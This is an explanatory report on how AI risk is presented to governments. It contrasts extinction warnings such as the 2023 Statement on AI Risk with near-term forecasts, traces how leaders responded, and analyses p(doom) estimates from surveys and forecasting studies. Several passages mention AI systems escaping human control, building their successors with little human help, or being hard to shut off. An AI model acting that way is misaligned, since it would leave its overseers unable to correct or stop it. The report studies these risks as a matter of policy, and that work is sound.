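# Extinction warnings or near-term evidence: how AI risk is presented to governments

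## What are the two ways of describing AI risk to a government?

People who want governments to act on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe those risks in two main ways. Extinction framing presents AI mainly as a threat to the survival of humanity. Near-term framing focuses on harms and capabilities that exist now or that experts expect within a few years, such as computer intrusions, fraud or help with building a biological weapon. An adviser who has fifteen minutes with a minister will usually have time for only one of them. Opening with extinction may convince the minister that the issue is urgent, or may make him unwilling to meet her again. He will probably follow an argument that starts with last month's test results and what could happen by next year, but he may then decide that AI can wait until the next budget.

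### The 2023 statement and a near-term forecast

The best-known example of extinction framing is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The full 22-word statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the first signatories. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta in 2023 and did not sign. Specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons signed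 too, as did Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress. Roose found it unusual that several of the executives were racing to build the technology they were warning about.

A short preamble said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion" of them. The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that each worried expert would know of the others and know that the others knew too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that for some industry leaders the statement was a "coming-out" after years of private worry. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In a post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction*,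 the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming extreme.

These aims concern who may say what in public. The sentence contains no call for legislation, and Hendrycks kept it short on purpose so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Its brevity also made it vague. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories had not specified the dangers, the remedies or who should be responsible for them. A minister who was fully persuaded by the sentence would still have needed advice on what to do.

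The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went a little further than the statement itself. It put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had endorsed a comparison of priorities and had not estimated the size of the risk. In the same release Hendrycks, who organised the statement, also listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks.

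One example of a near-term message is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of computer intrusion more effective, so that attacks would grow more frequent and more intense. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve, and thought fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by that date. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* defines each phrase as a range of probabilities: about 95% or more for "almost certain", 40% to just under 50% for "realistic possibility", and 25% to 35% for "unlikely". An official who reads the forecast learns what may go wrong, by when, on what condition and how sure the analysts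 are. The forecast covers only intrusion, so it does not address whether AI could end humanity.

### Severity, timing and confidence

The statement and the forecast differ in several ways at once, which is hard to see from the usual labels. "Extinction" describes severity and "near-term" describes time, so the two are not opposites. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) made a similar complaint about how researchers divide up their own field. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" combined four dimensions: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme. Their subject was research priorities, but the same dimensions apply to briefings with small changes. The first two both concern time, so a speaker has three choices: how severe an outcome to name, how soon to place it and how much confidence to express.

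Confusing them can derail an argument. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an exchange over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, could threaten humanity. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed they were imminent. Etzioni's evidence was about timing, while Bostrom's claim was about severity. A minister who heard only that superintelligence was not expected soon could easily have concluded that the risk was not serious.

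Many possible AI harms are worse than a stolen password but fall short of human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants can revise their ratings after seeing the group's answers. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing much changed. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale, so a purely financial disaster would count. Axios opened its story with the gravest of these outcomes, harm "that could kill millions".

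Timing separates the two framings less clearly than it did when Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Such a figure is often called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions vary.

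Dates also matter because governments have rules about which risks they plan for. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how officials compiled an earlier version of the national security risk assessment. They included a risk only if there was a credible possibility that it would occur within two years, which in general meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. This test allows very unlikely risks, but only if they could happen soon. The 2023 statement has no date, so officials could not use it to show that a risk meets the test. Hubinger's ten-year figure is more useful to them, though they would still have to estimate how much of the 10% falls in the first two years.

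The third choice is how much confidence to express. A speaker's claims are calibrated if the stated confidence matches how often such claims prove true, and neither framing guarantees this. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, makes a guarded claim about extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and changes to the climate. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer concludes that extinction would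 be very hard for AI to bring about, though not impossible, and he contrasts this with the view that superintelligence is nearly certain to wipe humanity out. British officials hedged in much the same way in 2023, writing in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* that they could not rule out an existential threat from future systems and that many experts thought it highly unlikely.

Vague wording can be misunderstood even when the speaker is careful. The UK government's *Legal Risk Guidance* (2015) warned that lawyers sometimes used the same words to mean different things, so ministers did not always clearly understand the risk of losing a case. "A serious risk from AI" can be misunderstood in the same way. British intelligence analysts separate the probability of an event from the soundness of the reasoning behind the estimate. An adviser can do the same by giving a probability of 10% and adding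 that she has little confidence in it.

The table sets these examples beside one invented claim, in the last row, which is near-term and overconfident.

| Claim | Outcome named | When | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 statement (Center for AI Safety) | Human extinction | No date | None stated |
| Vermeer in Scientific American | Human extinction | No date | Very hard for AI to achieve, but possible |
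| The view that Vermeer argues against | Human extinction | No date | Nearly certain |
| Hubinger, as reported by Constantin | Death of all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion lost | 2025 to 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |
| NCSC analysts | More frequent and intense intrusions | To 2027 | Almost certain |
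| "AI hackers will black out the capital this winter" | A long power cut | Within months | Certain, with no evidence given |

The last claim could be proved wrong sooner than any of the others, because by spring everyone would know whether the power had stayed on. Someone who considers extinction warnings reckless can still make equally reckless predictions about the next year.

Real briefings mix the two ways of describing AI risk. On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day he told a committee of legislators that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. This is a warning about loss of control,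 in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In that passage Burnham described the danger as near and spoke of significant harm, but did not mention extinction. He also spoke about a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which he said attackers had used AI tools.

### Attention, credibility, support and mobilisation

Whether a message works depends on what the speaker wants from it. One aim is attention, which means that people notice the message and spend time on it. Researchers can measure this by counting press coverage, online views or questions in parliament. A related aim is salience, or how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Someone can agree that AI might end humanity and still rank that risk below the cost of rent. Credibility is an official's willingness to believe a speaker and consult them again. Support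 for a policy means backing a named measure, such as compulsory testing of new models. Mobilisation means that people act on their concern, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a representative.

A message can do well on one of these and badly on another. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Constantin, but nobody could have predicted from that number how people with experience inside government would judge it. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", while Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that he too saw a meaningful risk.

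Someone can also agree with campaigners about the risk of extinction and still oppose a ban. Vermeer accepts that extinction is possible but rejects the demand to shut down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather governments funded safety research, cut nuclear arsenals and watched for pandemics.

### Ministers, legislators, staff, civil servants and the public

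The listeners differ too. Ministers make decisions and have to defend them against colleagues who want the same money. Legislators vote on bills and answer to constituents, so they risk little by repeating a warning their voters already believe. Their staff usually read the briefing first and have a large say in who gets a meeting, so a speaker who fails to persuade them may never reach the legislator. Civil servants turn a worry into a line in a risk register or a draft regulation, using entry rules and fixed vocabularies like the British ones above. Members of the public mostly encounter the message once, in a headline or a survey, and can agree with it without consequence.

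That last difference matters most for interpreting the evidence. Researchers can recruit a thousand members of the public in a day but can seldom recruit a minister, so many message tests, which compare people's responses to different wordings or themes, use the public. These tests can show which wording people agree with at the time, but not whether an official would take the speaker's call a year later, when the forecast has or hasn't come true. Officials, especially legislators, do consider public opinion, but they use it to judge what will win votes, not whether to trust a particular expert.

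Officials disagree about AI risk, as the public does. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes a week in September 2026 when the US president said he had no concerns about extinction, while American lawmakers and the European Union called for limits on AI. That December, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). A finding about "policymakers" based on one party or one capital may not apply to others.

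Messages also change between audiences. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which its staff published on the day Burnham spoke, explains how AI systems might build their successors with little or no human help. The staff wrote that the speed and extent of this were uncertain and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham passed some of that doubt on to the legislators. For the public, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", though the text around the quotation was more guarded. A pollster who tested that line would learn something about voters but very little about how a prime minister responds to a letter from his own scientists.

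## Did the 2023 extinction statement get governments' attention?

Within two days of the statement's publication, Britain's prime minister had reposted it and reporters had asked the White House about it twice. Five months later, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced AI, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on its dangers. The statement's influence is clearer for some kinds of attention than for others. Officials repeated its warning in some prominent speeches, which took only a few seconds. It may have helped bring about the new institutes, which, like summits, require money and staff, though other causes were pushing governments the same way. Binding rules are harder still, because governments must compel companies to act and defend the decision when they complain, and only timing connects the statement to any of those.

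### What leaders said

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave the warmest reply. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he reposted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. He told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would worry people and that he wanted to reassure them. He did not say how likely he thought extinction was. In Washington the following week, according to LBC, he said he would not get into "the business of scaremongering" but pointed out that "the creators themselves" had compared the risks with nuclear war and pandemics.

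Sunak went further in October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse before losing control of AI, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then read out the statement word for word. He immediately added reassurances that are not in the statement, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen.

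The White House responded more coolly. On 30 May a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether President Biden agreed that AI posed a risk of extinction (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Office of Management and Budget Director Shalanda Young*, 2023). She did not say whether he agreed. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time, said the country had to mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities, and recalled that the president and vice president had recently told company heads to make products safe before releasing them. She also attributed the extinction statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had not signed it, but he had signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in AI development, so she may have confused the two.

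The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously," he replied, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023). He spoke of promise and peril and, like Jean-Pierre, did not use the word "extinction". The question was one of the last he took, after about 40 minutes of questions mostly on Ukraine, Russia and China.

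Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full to the European Parliament on 13 September. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, introduced it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", but did not mention extinction again in the passage on AI. She asked legislators to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible, and proposed a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). She also offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, an odd proposal so soon after a warning about human extinction. She used the statement to show that the subject was serious, but her proposals would have made sense without it.

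### The summit and the institutes

Britain announced on 7 June 2023 that it would host the first global summit on AI safety, and held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit produced the two things Sunak had wanted, a first international statement on the nature of the risks and a panel of experts to report on the state of the science. The United States and China were among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also mentioned problems in keeping AI under human control, but did not mention extinction. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks and develop their own policies, but took on no legal obligations. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, led the scientific report, which appeared in full in January 2025.

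Sunak had announced the UK AI Safety Institute a week before the summit. He argued that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not leave them "marking their own homework". The institute was to examine new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. It built on the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that predated the statement and had £100 million in initial funding.

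The taskforce's purpose, however, seems to have changed over the summer. On 24 May, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) described the team's main job as advancing Britain's AI capability and improving public services, and mentioned safety in a sentence at the end. By October, Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as more than any other country had spent on AI safety. The extinction statement is one possible reason for the change, and the advice of Matt Clifford, who was helping Sunak develop the taskforce, is another. In early June, as LBC reported, Clifford warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", a severe near-term risk that falls short of extinction.

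Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American safety institute in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened. She acknowledged that some people feared for humanity's existence, but asked whether an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She was using the announcement to widen the meaning of "existential" so that it included harms AI was already causing. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, governments agreed to connect their institutes in an international network.

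### Binding rules

Britain had passed no law on advanced AI by the end of 2024. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the country's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A government white paper had taken much the same position that March, leaving AI to existing regulators.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. The requirement was binding, but a president can cancel an executive order without asking Congress, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025. The order also doesn't look like a response to the one-sentence extinction statement. In June 2023 the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) listed what the administration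 had done on AI so far, including a meeting with four company heads, a blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an earlier order against bias in federal systems.

Europe's AI Act was the most far-reaching law of the period and is the easiest to date. It came into force in August 2024, but the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, two years before the statement. On 11 May 2023, almost three weeks before the statement, two parliamentary committees voted to add duties for the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Mangin noted in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance* that negotiators were already preparing for their next round of talks on 2 October when von der Leyen quoted the statement. She may have hoped that quoting it would speed up the talks.

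| Government | Repeating the words | Creating a body or meeting | Binding rule by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sunak reposted the statement in May and read it aloud in October | Bletchley summit; AI Safety Institute | None |
| United States | Spokespeople answered questions about it without mentioning extinction | AI Safety Institute | Order requiring companies to report safety tests |
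| European Union | Von der Leyen read it aloud in September | Proposal for a global panel of experts | AI Act, proposed in 2021 |
| Bletchley signatories jointly | "Catastrophic" harm, but not extinction | International scientific report | None |

### What else was happening in the spring of 2023

The statement came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Boak (2023) described ChatGPT's sudden emergence as the background to the White House's efforts to work out how to regulate AI. The pause letter, signed by more than a thousand researchers and technologists, appeared in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

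American officials were already worried about AI before the statement. In early April, Biden told technology companies to address the risks their products posed to society, the economy and national security (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*). Later that month, Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency, compared AI with nuclear weapons, about a month before the statement made that comparison famous. She called AI the biggest issue "that we're going to deal with this century", according to MeriTalk.

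The British record is even weaker evidence that the statement got governments' attention. On 24 May, six days before it appeared, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom later signed it. The UK Government said afterwards that the meeting had covered risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". On 26 May, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), Sunak also met the head of Google's parent company. He had therefore heard the argument from some of the signatories before the statement was published. He had also already said that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour and that Britain was well placed to lead it, which was most of the case for a summit.

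The statement may still have mattered to Sunak. Reading a sentence about extinction aloud at the Royal Society was bolder than including a phrase near the end of a government press release, where few people would notice it. Hendrycks and his colleagues had wanted to make such talk respectable, and Sunak's October speech is about the best evidence that they succeeded. But the May meeting rules out the possibility that the statement first alerted him to the danger.

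Officials say they were influenced more by people than by documents. On 1 June, two days after the statement was widely reported, Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning", according to Fox News. Later that month, in San Francisco, Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks*, listed the people he was learning about AI from as his council of science advisers, the company heads he had met in May and the experts he was about to hear. Politicians do not always give their real reasons in public, and they like to be seen consulting experts. Still, no leader in these accounts names the statement as what changed their mind.

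### Did the companies steer officials?

Some critics accept that the statement got governments' attention and see that as the problem. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that company heads used talk of extinction to draw politicians away from discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on those harms. His main example is von der Leyen, who he says repeated the extinction framing, "a few seconds later" praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted, and afterwards pushed to weaken the AI Act.

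The speech only partly supports Kayser-Bril's argument. Between the quotation and the praise, von der Leyen urged legislators to adopt the AI Act quickly, and she wanted European companies to follow its principles voluntarily until it came into force. On that day, at least, she used the extinction warning to argue for a binding law. Kayser-Bril also allows for a less sinister explanation, that politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

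His argument fits Sunak better. In a single speech Sunak cited the developers' warnings as his reason to act, said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and noted that the companies had already given it privileged access to their models. That would have suited a company that wanted attention without legal obligations. But Sunak said his reason was that he believed in innovation and would always presume in its favour, and the March white paper shows that he had held back from new AI laws before the company heads came to see him. The companies may have been content with a policy he had already chosen.

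### Public interest stayed low

If the statement had influenced governments through public pressure, there should be signs of that pressure. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for them in worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement came out, but were very low even then. The Bletchley summit had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots.

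Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so the finding suits them. Search data are also a crude measure of attention. Google Trends shows how popular a phrase is relative to other points on the same chart, not how many people typed it, so charting a rare phrase beside a very popular one makes the rare one look flat. People who read about the statement on a front page also had no particular need to search for it. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say that the statement appears to have won more public and media attention than any other effort to communicate the most severe risks of AI.

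Even so, a brief peak from a tiny base does not look like a public campaign. Sunak announced his summit eight days after the statement, too soon for voters to have organised and demanded one. Any effect the statement had on him probably came through the people he was already meeting and the newspapers his staff read. Research suggests that elites and institutions normally settle the outcome on issues that few voters rank highly.

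### The signatories and the word

The statement probably got governments' attention more because of who signed it than because it used the word "extinction". Sunak said that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were issuing the warning. Von der Leyen put the developers first in her list of signatories. Neither explained how AI might kill everyone. Officials left extinction out when they had to choose their own words, in Washington and in the Bletchley declaration.

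At the end of March, Jean-Pierre laughed when a reporter asked her about a prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). On 30 May, after the heads of the leading companies had expressed a similar fear, she gave a careful answer. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the March prediction was blunter and a good deal had happened in between.

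Eminent signatories alone were not enough. Bengio and Musk signed the pause letter, but the White House was still non-committal about it, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The extinction statement differed because the heads of the three leading AI companies signed it and because it made no specific request, whereas the letter called for a six-month halt. A prime minister could repeat the statement without promising anything that would cost money or annoy an ally.

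The word "extinction" still mattered because it made the signatures news, and the signatories made the warning safe for a leader to repeat. If the same executives had signed a sentence about biased hiring software, Sunak would probably not have quoted it at the Royal Society. On this evidence, the statement deserves most of the credit for the extinction language in Sunak's and von der Leyen's speeches, and perhaps a modest share for the summit and the British taskforce's turn towards safety. It deserves less credit for the American institute and almost none for the AI Act. An adviser who warns a minister of extinction without the support of such signatories will probably find the minister less receptive.

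## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe tell an official?

The 2023 statement gave no probability, but some of its signatories have given one elsewhere. These p(doom) figures look like the estimates that officials already receive for floods and pandemics. A minister who hears "20%" can conclude that the speaker is worried, but she can't learn anything about the size of the risk without knowing what the 20% refers to and how the speaker arrived at it. Even then, well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

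### Outcome, date and condition

Some of the best-known probability estimates do not clearly refer to extinction, and the outcomes they describe could leave billions of people alive. Dario Amodei has put a 10–25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to stop companies racing to build superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of AI turning out "catastrophic".

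The periods these estimates cover vary just as much. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, from September 2026, covers the next ten years. That autumn, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% if anyone builds superintelligence, but he did not name a period (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Many surveys ask about the period up to 2100. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. For British officials who plan two years ahead, the risk implied by Hubinger's figure is probably lower than the roughly 2% that an even spread would give. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, so he presumably expects most of the danger to come later.

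Hubinger's estimate was also conditional on the world lacking proper safeguards. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), left out both this condition and the ten-year period. An official who saw only the headline would have learned a percentage and an outcome, but not when or under what circumstances the outcome might happen.

Conditions can change a figure a great deal. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Suppose a minister accepts that figure and thinks there is a 50% chance that development goes ahead unimpeded in this way. The overall risk has two parts:

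overall risk = (chance of unimpeded development × risk if unimpeded) + (chance of restraint × risk under restraint)

The first part, 0.5 × 70%, contributes 35 percentage points. The second part depends on how dangerous she thinks AI would be under restraint. If she puts that risk at 10%, it adds 5 points, for a total of 40%. Someone who quotes 70% and someone who quotes 40% may therefore agree about everything. If she is 90% sure that governments will step in, Williams's scenario contributes only 7 points.

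A minister deciding whether to regulate needs the gap between 70% and 10%, which is how much restraint would reduce the risk if both estimates were right. The 40% is the least useful number in this example for her, and an overall figure can even mislead her. For example, a low estimate of flood risk may depend on engineers continuing to maintain the barrier, in which case it is not a reason to stop funding their work.

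Small changes of wording cause similar trouble in surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, where the organisers had added "unimpeded" to a standard question, though people who attend such events are hardly typical. Professional forecasters can make wording mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts what share of the panel would eventually judge that AI progress had been rapid, but first published the answer as the probability of rapid progress. Readers objected in November 2025, and the institute then restored the original wording, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

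### What AI researchers estimate

The most widely quoted survey is now three years old. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They divided most of them among three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

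| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the researchers seem to have found the danger more plausible when the question described how it might happen. Adding a deadline made little difference.

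Speakers can also choose between the survey's mean and its median. A campaigner can cite the mean risk of 16% and a sceptic the median of 5%, and both are quoting the survey correctly. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%.

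Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues also warn that expertise in AI does not bring special skill at forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower if they saw the odds of other rare events beforehand.

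Some of the survey's other forecasts have already proved wrong. In 2023 the respondents as a group expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI did both within three years. The error was about speed rather than danger, but the 5% came from people who expected much slower progress than occurred. In July 2025 Grace wrote, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

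Kauk put the first of the three questions to 241 AI language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. He suspects that the models mostly repeat what people have written, including published polls. A ministerial aide who asks a chatbot for the figure will probably get something near 10%, and may mistake it for a consensus.

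### The gap between forecasters and experts

The most careful attempt to settle the disagreement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, mostly in politics and economics. It asked both groups for probabilities and encouraged them to persuade each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that these numbers "seem very big".

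The groups were further apart on AI alone. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave at least 12% and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

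Few people changed their minds after months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group saw a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics saw a 0.12% chance. Many of their differences came from broad views of how the world works, which a briefing is unlikely to change.

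These results are from before ChatGPT or soon after it, and the institute's newer panel is more current. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is far worse than any war in history but well short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. These pairs are more useful to an official than a single number because they show how much the estimates depend on the speed of AI progress, which she can follow in the news. They do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same amount, since a world with slow progress might differ in other ways.

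The two groups gave similar estimates for less extreme harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters, who had been the most sceptical about extinction in 2022, were if anything slightly more worried than the experts about a serious accident or attack.

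| Who | When they said it | Outcome | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| Bengio | 2023 | "Catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated | 20% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | None | 5% (median) |
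| Amodei | By 2025 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% (medians) |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Death of all humans | Ten years | No proper safeguards | Over 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | Creation of superintelligence | About 50% |
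| Williams | 2026 | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The two highest figures in the table, from Williams and Irving, both date from autumn 2026, but they are not evidence of a trend. Each is one person's view, given during a public argument about extinction. The 2026 panel, whose members did not volunteer their views during a controversy, gave much lower figures, even for a less extreme outcome.

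### Why experts disagree

Individual experts differ even more widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the risk at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", but did not ask for probabilities.

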